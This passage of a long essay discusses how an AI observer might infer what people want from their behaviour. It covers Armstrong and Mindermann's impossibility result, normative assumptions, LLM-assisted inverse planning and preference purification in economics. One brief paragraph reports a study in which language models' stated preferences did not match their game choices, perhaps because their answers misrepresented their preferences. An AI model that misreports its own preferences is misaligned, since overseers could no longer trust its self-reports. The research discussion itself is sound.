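| Anti-rational, wants the phone and wants to be honest | −1 | −1 | 1 | possible | excluded |
| Anti-rational, wants the sword and wants to lie | 1 | −1 | 1 | possible | possible |

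The person in the last row would like to hide their love of swords but fails at everything they attempt, so they always reveal it. This interpretation survives because the observer has assumed only that the words are accurate, not that the person meant them to be. But the assumption does exclude the third row, the exact negative of the first, which neither behaviour nor simplicity could do.

If the person can also act to make the sword more likely, their actions become informative. Someone who tries to get the sword and then says they are happy with it is rational about gifts. They might still be anti-rational about speech, but a model that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech needs a longer description, so a simplicity prior favours the uniformly rational model. The simplicity prior is useful here because the assumption about regret has already fixed the sign of the reward.

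According to the post, an observer can treat such an assumption either as an extra update or as a change to the prior over pairs, with the same result. The assumption is therefore part of the conditional prior, which observing behaviour never changes.

The assumption is also false in many situations. A person who opens a present in front of a formal but beloved relative will say they are happy whatever the present is. One reader of the post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which someone regrets every choice and their regret reveals nothing. The observer could add exceptions, but would then need a long description of when the assumption applies, and the simplicity prior would no longer clearly favour the sensible account. Armstrong still thinks the weaker claim, that stated regret is often correct, is somewhat useful. This seems fair, since that claim would at least count against the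 idea that most people want the opposite of what they say.

### Checking one statement against another

A second *Normative assumptions* post objects to the proposal to train a program to recognise and discount lies, because a labelled database of lies consists of more human statements. If one group of people labels what another group says, the program learns to classify the second group's statements according to the first group's biases.

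Another reader of Armstrong's work proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Wants should influence both equally, but many biases don't. For example, people give less weight to the future when they act than when they describe their preferences. An observer would then treat any difference between actions and approval as bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions the observer needs, but the observer would mistake a bias that affects both equally for a want.

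Such biases seem to exist. Keys and Schwartz (2007), in *"Leaky" Rationality*, argue that the processes behind apparently irrational choices also affect how people later experience the results. Suppose a shopper buys a coat because a label says it is half its usual price. If the label also makes her enjoy owning the coat more, her later satisfaction isn't independent evidence that she chose well. Keys and Schwartz doubt that such choices are typically irrational, so the example could also support counting the label's effect as part of what she values.

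A conflict between statements and actions doesn't show which to believe. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a model of preferences and decision errors to language models' answers to questions, then used it to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when there was nothing further to plan for. In every game, all the language models earned more for themselves than predicted. Their answers may have misrepresented their preferences, or they may have made different errors in the games than in answering the questions.

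### Two poker programs

An observer who could look inside the agent would have more evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. Her two kings and the five cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two red tens. If all pairs of unseen cards are equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

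Alice may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win. In this hand, the rewards for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

| What Alice wants | She thinks Bob's hand is worse | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| The money | call | fold |
| Bob | fold | call |

Alice's call excludes two of the four combinations, but leaves one in which she wants the money and one in which she wants Bob. She is rational in both, so an observer who assumes she is rational still can't tell which she wants without knowing what she believes.

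*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, an earlier post about a similar hand, suggests that watching Alice for longer might not settle the question. If she wants Bob, she could still have played to win all evening because she thought he would most enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not work either, since people have strong motives to mislead each other about poker and attraction. The post grants that giving Alice more possible actions would probably reveal more, but a realistic observer would also have to consider more possible beliefs and motives.

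Now suppose Alice is a program and the observer can read it. Armstrong and Mindermann give two versions: one estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. If the estimates are 0.999 and 0.2 respectively, both programs call. Anyone who read them would say the first wants money and the second wants Bob. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes this approach as giving up the principle that two algorithms with the same inputs and outputs are the same algorithm.

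But this conclusion depends on the names of the variables. In the second program, the number 0.2 is labelled "chance of winning", but the code shows only that it falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks that Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, a low number goes with a weak hand for Bob, and a better label would be "chance of losing". Under that label, the same program describes Alice calling because she expects to win the money. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* raises this difficulty and suggests what would resolve it. It would be reasonable to interpret the number as Alice's estimate of her chance of winning if the number for confident behaviour falls whenever a confident Bob turns out to have had good cards and rises when he turns out to have had bad ones, or if it also rises when Alice's own cards are better.

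Accuracy can't be the only test, because people also have inaccurate beliefs. In the post's example, Alice has to guess which word Bob is hinting at in the game Codenames. Her model of his word associations is wrong and gets worse with every round. On its own, that model might be a device for losing the game. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more plausible that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong argues that if an agent's internal structure is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of it make sense.

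This seems right about beliefs, which an observer can compare with the cards, but it doesn't fully settle what an agent wants. Even if the number certainly represents her chance of winning, someone could still say that the first Alice wants to lose and always acts against that wish. To rule this out, the observer needs something like the definition discussed under charity, that a want is whatever leads an agent to select actions that achieve it. The code is then very useful, because the observer can look for the part that selects actions.

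A human brain has no labelled variables. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could partly make up for this by showing how the brain handles particular concepts and images. An observer would still need to know which patterns of activity represent a chance of winning and which represent wanting to win.

### A short rule can extract a complex reward

In the debate about simplicity, Armstrong had said that excluding every bad reward would in effect mean writing the good one by hand. He later argued that a normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it selects if it can use information from inside the agent. Suppose a program contains one routine that turns any history of events into a number, and a second that uses the first to choose an action. Following a short rule, an observer could look for this structure, check that the program acts by running the second routine on the first,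 and report the first as the reward, or report a reward of zero if the structure isn't there.

The rule might take a few thousand bits and the reward a million, because the rule only has to find the reward already in the program. The rule can't work for every program, since no general method can check what arbitrary code does. It would also return zero for a human brain, which has no such tidy division. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated rule designed only for people, and sees no reason it would have to be as complex as the reward it found.

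He is right that the assumption needn't contain the answer. But a short description doesn't show that a rule is correct, because a rule that reports the negative of the first routine is hardly any longer, and "report whatever reward makes the agent's actual behaviour best" may be shorter.

Armstrong also considers an optimistic case in which people label a few examples, such as marking one instance of anchoring as a bias, and a learning program infers the general categories. He worries that biases may have too little in common for this to work. Racial bias and hindsight bias seem quite different from anchoring, and some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble one another.

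The second *Normative assumptions* post shows how much such labels depend on people's own assumptions. In the usual anchoring experiment, people pay more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In another version, the seller first compliments or insults them, and Armstrong expects them to pay more after a compliment. In a third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast. He would call the effect a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second. In all three, an event that doesn't change the product changes what people pay. To label the versions differently, we have to judge that random numbers don't matter to people but that feelings and reputation do. One reader pointed out that someone could simply enjoy anchoring on numbers and be happy to pay extra for it. Almost everyone would reject this explanation, but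 an observer who knew only the policy would have no grounds for rejecting it.

### Language models as a source of the shared assumptions

Language models are trained on an enormous number of human judgements of this kind. Predicting when people will call an action selfish, confused or weak-willed helps a model predict what they write. A model could therefore learn the assumptions people use to interpret each other, even if nobody lists them.

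Several research groups now use language models to supply parts of a Bayesian inference about goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested this on a scenario in which a person chooses between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. The person walks towards the Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes and estimated how likely each step would be under each hypothesis. The researchers gave all the hypotheses equal prior probability and combined the estimates by Bayes' rule.

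Over ten runs, the method assigned an average probability of 48.4 per cent to the intended answer, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o assigned it 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the method assigned this answer only 0.3 per cent, and put 41.8 per cent on three hypotheses in which the person had weak or changeable tastes.

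The prior over tastes was uniform, but GPT-4o's estimates of how someone with given tastes would walk were an implicit rationality model. If GPT-4o had predicted that people avoid the food they like, the same steps would have supported different tastes. *AutoToM* (2025) relies on a language model even more. The model proposes a small set of hypotheses, the method discards the unlikely ones, and the model estimates every probability in the calculation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot building something with a person uses a language model to predict what the person would do under each possible goal, and compares the predictions with what the person did.

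Other methods use language models to supply assumptions about the reward. *GRACE* (2025) uses one to write reward functions as code from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to infer which features of a situation matter to someone. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and has to learn from demonstrations and short instructions. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks the positions of the mug-carrying hand and the laptop as relevant, and training penalises a reward that changes with anything else. If the instruction is only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and suggests what the demonstrator wanted to avoid.

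Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data. Their simulated people had 242 possible preferences, each a combination of things to be near, things to avoid and things that didn't matter. The language model helped to identify which features mattered, but the sign of the reward still depended on a Boltzmann model in which people tend to choose what they want. These experiments show that human common sense makes inference more efficient when people pursue their goals fairly well, but they don't test whether a language model can recognise people who pursue their goals badly.

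### Reporting human judgements and deferring to them

There is some evidence that a language model can report how people would interpret someone, though whether that interpretation should settle what the person wants is a separate question. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared several models with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people had made. But the models' inferences about someone from their choices correlated highly with those of human observers. People also expect each other to be more rational than they are, and the models seem to have learned this expectation.

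Newer models make similar errors. Researchers from the Higher School of Economics and the University of Lausanne tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a game where players try to guess a number that depends on everyone else's guesses. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025), the models greatly overestimated how rational and strategic people are.

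But the match with human judgement isn't complete. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely others are to know it too, an error called the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) found no sign of this error in GPT-5, which gave nearly 100 per cent probability to the answer that fitted the other person's beliefs. A system like this may judge beliefs better than people do, but that makes it a less accurate record of how people interpret each other.

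Language models can also infer preferences from too little evidence. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), people had chosen 28 units of an invented currency called Tenits over 26 of another called Tanas. In every query, ChatGPT-4o inferred that people preferred Tenits, although they may just have wanted the larger amount. The paper calls this inference logically incorrect. Across the models tested, the supposed preference influenced their own choices almost as much as a real preference had in an earlier experiment.

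More data could correct some of these errors. A model that overestimates how rational people are will mispredict their choices, and training on real choices can improve its predictions. The same training could not show that Alice wants what people think she wants, because compatible pairs predict the same choices. A model can learn how people judge Alice by observing their behaviour, but this doesn't establish that their judgement is correct.

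Suppose 70 out of 100 people would say Alice's eight days of rest were a mistake, and the other 30 would say she likes working at the last minute. Suppose also that a model predicts this split exactly. If a program then assigned a 70 per cent probability to Alice wanting to start earlier, this would be correct only if the share of people who hold an opinion were the probability that it is true. Nothing in the model's training supports that assumption, and a more accurate model would not help, because the predicted split is already exact.

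## Whether the choice of prior is a value judgment

The 70 people who call Alice's rest a mistake and the 30 who don't may disagree about a fact, in which case one group is wrong about her, even if nobody can find out which. Or they may agree about everything that goes on in her head but disagree about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. In that second case, choosing a prior over rationality models looks more like making a value judgment than estimating a fact.

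### A belief or a definition

On the *factual reading*, there is a truth about what Alice wants, and the prior is a fallible belief about it. An observer who gives a probability of 0.55 to her wanting X is like someone guessing how a coin landed inside a box, where the guess is right or wrong even though nobody can open the box to check.

On the *defining reading*, which is Armstrong's, the assumptions that separate compatible pairs are part of what "Alice's reward" means, so there is no reward independent of them for an observer to discover. Asking which compatible pair is the true one is then like asking whether Pluto is a planet after astronomers have measured everything about it, when some answers have better reasons behind them but no new fact could settle the question. So when Armstrong considers the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, he asks whether we think it defines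 human reward well.

Probabilities fit the factual reading more easily. A coin can have a 70 per cent probability of showing heads. Whether Pluto is a planet depends on how "planet" is defined, so a 70 per cent probability that it is one makes sense only if it is about something else, such as how astronomers will vote. Someone who accepts the defining reading and still wants a prior has to explain what its probabilities are about. They could be about which definition people would choose after thinking it over, which would at least be a fact, though hard to observe.

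The factual reading requires *realism about mental states*, the view that wants are real states of a person that an observer can get wrong. Petersen's definition of valuing, which looks at how a system selects its actions, can support this view. He applies it to a machine that bends wire into paperclips. An ordinary one stops as soon as the wire feeds badly, so hardly anyone would say that it wants to make paperclips. But Petersen thinks we should say that it literally wants to make them if it could fetch more wire, protect its power supply, try out new designs and persuade people to bring it materials.

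Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong describes the division of a person into a rationality model and a reward as a stance of this kind, and says the division is not a natural fact about the world. Dennett adopts the stance to predict what an agent will do, whereas Armstrong adopts it to extract preferences so that someone can satisfy them. This difference matters because Dennett can test the beliefs and desires he attributes by checking his predictions. If we treat a strong chess program as a skilled player who wants to lose, we will predict its moves badly. But all pairs of rationality model and reward that are compatible with a person's behavior predict it equally well, so this test can't choose between them.

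Two descriptions can fit the same life, as in Petersen's discussion of Ebenezer Scrooge. Scrooge hoards money for years and then starts giving it away. He may have stopped wanting wealth and come to want good cheer, or he may always have wanted to be happy and learned that money was a poor way to get there. Petersen accepts either description. But someone who wanted to help Scrooge in the early years would have had to choose between them, because keeping his accounts would help a man who wanted wealth, while getting him out to dinner would help one who wanted to be happy.

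One reader objected that Armstrong's account presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that no moral claim is true independently of what people think. A moral realist could explain the same observations differently. The objection has some force. Armstrong says that normative assumptions are not correct or incorrect in themselves, since nobody can deduce them from observation. That doesn't follow, because there are facts nobody can now observe, such as what a particular Roman soldier ate on his last birthday. But treating normative assumptions as factual claims requires only realism about minds, not moral realism. Someone could deny that there are moral facts and still believe there is a fact about what Alice wants, just as there is about her blood pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with all of these positions, because it shows only that behaviour doesn't determine the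 reward.

### Exercise on Tuesday

We can ask what a prior does without first deciding whether realism is true. We call the choice of a prior a substantive value judgment if changing the prior changes what should be done for the person without changing any prediction.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to exercise on Tuesday. The effort has a value of −6 on the day and the better health that follows has a value of 8, but they halve the value of anything in the future. On Monday they halve both values, while on Tuesday they halve only the value of better health.

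$$\text{Monday: }\tfrac12(-6+8)=+1\qquad\qquad\text{Tuesday: }-6+\tfrac12\times 8=-2$$

So on Monday they plan to exercise on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes they skip it. We will assume the observer knows all these figures, including the halving, which is hard to establish from choices.

If the halving is an error, exercise is worth $8-6=2$ to this person, and a helpful program should get them to do it, perhaps by booking a class with a friend who will be waiting. If the halving is part of what they want, making them exercise on Tuesday leaves them worse off by $6-4=2$, and the program should leave them alone. Both accounts predict exactly the same plans and cancellations because they use the same numbers.

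They also predict the same requests for help. Someone who foresees on Monday that they will change their mind on Tuesday would give up anything worth up to 1 for a booking they couldn't cancel, since the plan is worth 1 to them on Monday. This follows from the halving, whether or not the halving is an error. But if it is not an error, what the person wants on Monday counts as a want too. A program then frustrates that want if it refuses the booking on Monday, and frustrates what the person wants on Tuesday if it enforces the booking. Leaving the person alone favors what they want on Tuesday.

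The table applies the test to this choice and to three others.

| Change in the assumptions | Could any observation come out differently? | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Double every reward, with behaviour unchanged | no | no |
| Assume more infections among the 36 people without a result in the HIV survey | yes, if someone traces and tests them | yes |
| Assume that the person counts future amounts in full | yes, they would exercise on Tuesday | yes |
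| Treat the halving as an error instead of a want | no | yes |

Doubling the rewards is a matter of convention, and the next two changes are about facts someone could check. Only the last change is a value judgment by this test.

A realist can reply that some ordinary beliefs also pass the test. Suppose two theories agree about every possible measurement of an unresponsive patient but disagree about whether the patient is in pain. Changing the probability of one theory changes whether the doctor should give a painkiller but doesn't change any prediction. Most people would still say that the patient either is or is not in pain. So passing the test doesn't prove that there is no fact of the matter, though it does show that no evidence will ever correct the choice and that the patient bears the consequences.

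By this test, the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want is also a value judgment, because the negated pair predicts the same behaviour but calls for the opposite help. If this assumption is part of the meaning of "want", as the discussion of charity suggested, nobody could sensibly reject it, but it would still be a value judgment because value judgments don't have to be controversial.

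### How economists separate mistakes from wants

Economists traditionally measured people's welfare by what they chose. This requires choices to be consistent, and experiments have found many that aren't. In one experiment, some students had just received a coffee mug and reported the price at which they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was \$7.12 for the sellers and \$3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. Psychologists can explain the gap by saying that losses feel larger than gains. But *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that this explanation doesn't settle which figure is irrational.

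Some economists have tried to avoid the question. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Bernheim, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, presents this as a way to do without "potentially unverifiable assumptions concerning underlying objectives". But this criterion can't rank the exerciser's options, because they choose exercise on Monday and rest on Tuesday. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people make when they can't process information properly or carry out their intentions. This moves the judgment about error into the rule for discarding choices. Exercise is better if we discard Tuesday's choice because the person is tired, but rest is better if we discard Monday's because they have forgotten what exercise feels like.

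The criterion also never overrules a choice that a person makes consistently, so it can't classify anyone as anti-rational. This restriction is sensible, but it is itself a normative assumption.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) accept that such assumptions are necessary and try to choose weak ones. Infante and colleagues describe their method as assuming that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one, then inferring people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a bag holds 40 red balls and 60 black ones, and a man would rather have £10 if the next ball is red than £10 if it is black. Under these assumptions, he must mistakenly believe that red is at least as likely as black. The analyst then works out what he would have chosen with the correct belief. This seems right for nearly everyone, but it excludes the possibility that he knows the odds and enjoys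 winning on red.

*Preference purification* is the philosopher Daniel Hausman's name for the strategy of working out what people would choose without their mistakes and using that as a measure of welfare. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the strategy famous in their book *Nudge*, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In the exercise case, only self-control matters, and a person with complete self-control carries out Monday's plan only if self-control means following that plan.

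Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes an *inner rational agent*, with consistent preferences of its own, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this information doesn't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards the more prominent one. His choice then depends on the display just as Joe's does, and removing Joe's errors has uncovered no hidden preference.

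This seems a strong argument against assuming that a purified preference always exists. It doesn't show that one never does, and Infante and colleagues accept that one exists in some cases. They think it reasonable, for example, to say that a customer makes a mistake by choosing a more expensive energy tariff when the same product is sold for less. The exerciser's case is harder to classify. SuperReasoner could certainly carry out the plan, but it is unclear which facts about effort and health would determine how much weight he should give the future.

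Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of purification, which they call *regularisation*. An economist modelling unemployment may have to assign one home address to a worker who has two, and can do this for convenience without claiming to have found the worker's true home. A doctor could tidy up an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers in the same way. Regularisation is close to the defining reading of a prior, while purification goes with the factual reading. But the doctor's changes determine which treatment the patient gets, so they need a better justification than convenience.

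Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also distinguished his view from the behavioural economists' approach, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in their response, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse it. Others have tried to save purification without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (how their attitudes fit together), and argues that purification needs only the second. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also answers the objection about inner rational agents. These replies may show that purification is coherent, but they don't pick out one answer for the exerciser, because always exercising and no longer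 planning to exercise would make the exerciser's attitudes fit together equally well.

A post on an LSE blog suggests why there may be no single answer. People's basic desires, such as those for health and for tasty food, are often vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. Inconsistent choices could then reflect different permissible trade-offs on different days. The post recommends assuming they do unless there is a specific reason, such as a false belief, to suspect a mistake. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me* recommends looking at a pattern of choices over time when people admit to a self-control problem. Someone committed to their health may do nothing wrong by skipping one Tuesday, but skipping every Tuesday would fail to express the commitment. These proposals differ about how to help the same person, even though they don't disagree about how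 that person will behave.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, make the values in this dispute explicit. They formalise three:

- *Normative individualism* allows an option to be better for someone only if they would choose it in some context, and requires it to be better if they would choose it in every context.
- *Normative context-independence* requires the same ranking in every context.
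- *Consumer sovereignty* makes whatever the person chooses in a context better for them in that context.

If a person chooses exercise on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday, individualism permits either verdict on exercise, because the person has made both choices. Consumer sovereignty makes exercise better on Monday and worse on Tuesday. Context-independence requires the same verdict on both days but doesn't determine which. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev show that consumer sovereignty and context-independence conflict whenever choices vary with context, so an analyst has to give up one of them or not judge such cases. They note that studies of choice over time often assume that people would rather be more patient, and suspect that this reflects the theorists' own preferences.

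### Disagreement about what counts as a mistake

It would matter less that the judgment goes beyond the evidence if people everywhere agreed about which choices are mistakes. They do agree about many simple cases, but even experts disagree with their own first reactions to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the prize each gamble gives for each ticket in a lottery of 100 tickets.

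| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | \$2,500,000 | \$500,000 |
| 3 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | \$2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. The gambles in each pair differ only if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, and for those tickets the choice between 1 and 2 is the same as the choice between 3 and 4.

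Leonard Savage, whose axioms rule out these preferences, had them himself when he first saw the puzzle. He then laid out the tickets in this way, concluded that he preferred gamble 3 after all, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had no proof that this was the right correction. He could also have kept his preference for gamble 4 and switched to gamble 2, or kept both preferences and given up the axiom.

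In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study, most of the people who had violated Savage's axiom still did so after reading arguments for and against it. We could conclude that they can't follow the argument, or that they understood it and care about certainty for its own sake. The violations belong in the rationality model under the first explanation and in the reward under the second. A prior that treats every departure from expected utility theory as an error rules out the second explanation, as Savage would, before anyone has made a choice.

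Joan Miller found less direct evidence in how people explain behaviour. American adults tended to cite the person's character, while Indian adults tended to cite duties and circumstances. The difference was much smaller among young children, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation from their culture. The evidence is less direct because Miller's subjects could have explained an act differently while agreeing that it was a mistake. But explanations and judgments of error often go together. Someone who attributes Alice's late start to laziness will probably see a fault to correct, while someone who attributes it to her family's demands on her time may not.

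People disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a designer has no single human standard to adopt. This disagreement doesn't prove that there is no truth about mistakes, since people also disagree about medical questions that have right answers.

### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann apply Hume's argument about "is" and "ought" to rewards, treating the person's behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

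The comparison with Hume's is-ought gap combines two steps, one from what Alice does to what she wants, and another from what she wants to what anyone should do for her. For a realist about mental states, "Alice wants to finish the paper" is a factual claim, so the gap in the first step is the one between evidence and anything we can't observe directly. Hume's gap arises in the second step, because even complete knowledge of Alice's wants wouldn't imply that a program should satisfy them.

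Hausman gives reasons to keep the steps separate. He argues that satisfying people's preferences is often good evidence of their well-being but doesn't constitute it, because people can prefer things on the basis of false beliefs or knowingly act against their own interests. Suppose brain research established that the exerciser doesn't misjudge anything and really cares half as much about later benefits. A doctor might accept this and still think the exerciser would be better off exercising.

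On the defining reading, the two steps become one: Armstrong wants to extract preferences in order to satisfy them, so deciding what counts as Alice's reward is already deciding what to do for her. Hume's argument then applies directly. The is-ought argument therefore describes the defining reading well but does little to support it, because a realist would not accept that the reward is an "ought".

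### Reporting only the probabilities

A designer might hope to leave value judgments to other people by reporting only probabilities. Philosophers of science argued about a similar proposal in the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

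Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For example, a scientist would have to know whether a vaccine was meant for children or for monkeys before declaring it safe, but not before reporting the probability that it is safe.

We can apply both views to the exerciser. Let $q$ be the probability that the halving is an error. Making the person exercise gains 2 if it is and loses 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is

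$$2q-2(1-q)=4q-2$$

The program should therefore intervene if $q$ is above 0.5. If we think pushing people into something they don't want is three times as bad as letting them miss something they do want, the threshold rises to 0.75. This is the kind of value judgment Rudner had in mind. Jeffrey would tell the analyst to report $q$ and let someone else set the threshold.

This division of labour works well when evidence determines most of the probability, as it would after a large vaccine trial. In the exerciser's case, an analyst who starts at 0.4 and another who starts at 0.6 will still report those figures however many Tuesdays they observe. If the threshold is 0.5, the choice of analyst therefore determines the decision.

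It is also hard to tell such a probability from a value. Suppose the first analyst stays at 0.4 but counts the benefit of justified help 2.25 times as heavily as the second analyst does. The ratio of the case for helping to the case against is then

$$\frac{0.4\times2.25}{0.6}=1.5=\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

The two analysts will now give the same advice about this person whatever the stakes are. Nobody could ever settle a bet on whether the halving is an error, so we can't find out which analyst has the better estimate, as we normally could once the truth came out. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.4 therefore has the same practical effect as caring more about missed exercise. Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. The objection is stronger than usual here, because the number doesn't summarise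 any evidence.

A realist can still defend the analyst's number as an honest statement of belief. If a separate argument about the nature of wants makes it more likely that the halving is an error, 0.6 may be more reasonable than 0.4. The analyst would have to publish that argument along with the number, because the defence depends on it. On the defining reading, the number is a proposal about how to treat people.

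Jeffrey's advice does work for a conditional report: if the halving is a mistake, the exercise class is worth 2 to this person, and if the halving is what they want, the class is worth −2. An analyst can establish both claims without any view about $q$, but whoever decides whether to book the class needs one.

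## Ways to end the regress of priors

Suppose that whoever decides about the exercise class settles on a probability of 0.6 that the halving is an error. Asked why, they might say that plans made in advance usually reflect what people want better than choices made on the day. But we can ask for a reason for that view too, and then for a reason for the reason. The general argument goes as follows:

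1. Behaviour doesn't favour one compatible pair over another, so an observer who favours one is relying on a prior.
2. Other priors fit the behaviour equally well, so the observer needs a reason to use this one.
3. Behaviour can't supply the reason, so it has to come from a further standard, such as a hyperprior or a rule about which priors are reasonable.
4. Other standards would favour other priors, so the observer needs a reason to use this standard.
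5. The chain of reasons therefore stops at a standard with no further support, returns to a standard it has already used, or never ends.

Philosophers call this pattern Agrippa's trilemma and apply it to all beliefs. Averaging over a hyperprior to get a single prior doesn't escape the trilemma, because we can still ask why the observer should use that average.

### The same regress in science

Scientists can be asked to justify their priors too. Suppose a weather bureau is considering ten rules for setting its prior probabilities of rain. After a thousand days it can compare each rule's forecasts with the weather and drop the rules that did badly. A sceptic could still ask why a rule that worked in the past should work tomorrow, and the bureau couldn't answer without assuming that patterns tend to continue. So scientists also have to stop at an assumption they can't justify. But the assumption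 is very general, all the forecasters already share it, and they can then settle most of their other disagreements by observing the weather.

Nobody can test ten rules for setting priors over rationality models in this way. Rules that differ only in how they divide probability among compatible pairs all lead to the same forecasts about Alice, and nobody ever announces her true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior isn't enough here, a claim Kokotajlo meant to question with his analogy with physics. If the claim is right, an observer of Alice needs at least one assumption that the weather bureau doesn't.

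### Stopping at an assumption people share

Armstrong and Mindermann propose deliberately choosing where to stop and assuming as little as possible at that point. They consider Boltzmann rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and a simplicity prior too weak. They hope that minimal normative assumptions between the two would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. Weak assumptions are appealing partly because a detailed but mistaken model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with great confidence.

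No further argument supports the assumption where the regress stops, but that assumption might be less arbitrary if nearly everyone accepts it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people agree about who is being irrational because they share normative assumptions. If they are right, a designer who adopted those assumptions would not be imposing a private opinion.

How strongly people's agreement on an assumption supports it depends on whether they judged independently and how often they judge such things correctly. Suppose ten people accept an assumption that had an even chance of being true, and each judges such things correctly 60 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, their agreement raises the odds that it is true to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to one. If they all picked it up from the same upbringing, they count as one judge, and the odds are only 1.5 to one. If each judges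 correctly only 40 per cent of the time, agreement among ten independent judges makes the odds about 58 to one against the assumption. We would need some other way to find out what people want before we could measure how often they judge it correctly.

Agreement is more useful if normative assumptions define what we mean by "want". The metre could have been a different length, but an engineer who needs others to understand a drawing has a good reason to use the usual one. Similarly, if practically everyone uses "want" in a way that implies people mostly pursue what they want, a designer has a good reason to adopt that usage, which excludes the anti-rational Alice.

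This doesn't help with the exercise class, because people who agree that we mostly pursue our wants can still disagree about whether Tuesday's halving is an error. Many people would reject any assumption strong enough to settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research finding that basic intuitions about rationality differ between cultures and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that someone's choice of a compatible pair reflects that person's culture, personality and history. A designer could go with the majority, but would then have to decide whose opinions to count, which starts the regress again. Wide agreement therefore seems a good basis for fixing the sign of a reward, but not for settling most of the details.

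### Interpreting people as they want to be interpreted

Another proposal lets the people being interpreted decide how to interpret them. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, sets out a version of it in *New year, new research agenda post* (2022). He imagines a system with unlimited computing power that works in repeated rounds:

1. It produces a huge number of models that predict the world and also make claims about what people value.
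2. It scores the models by some starting rules, which might reward accurate predictions, simplicity and agreement with a few labelled examples.
3. It infers people's values from the best models, including their preferences about how others should model them.
4. It adjusts the scoring rules slightly to fit those preferences, and starts again.

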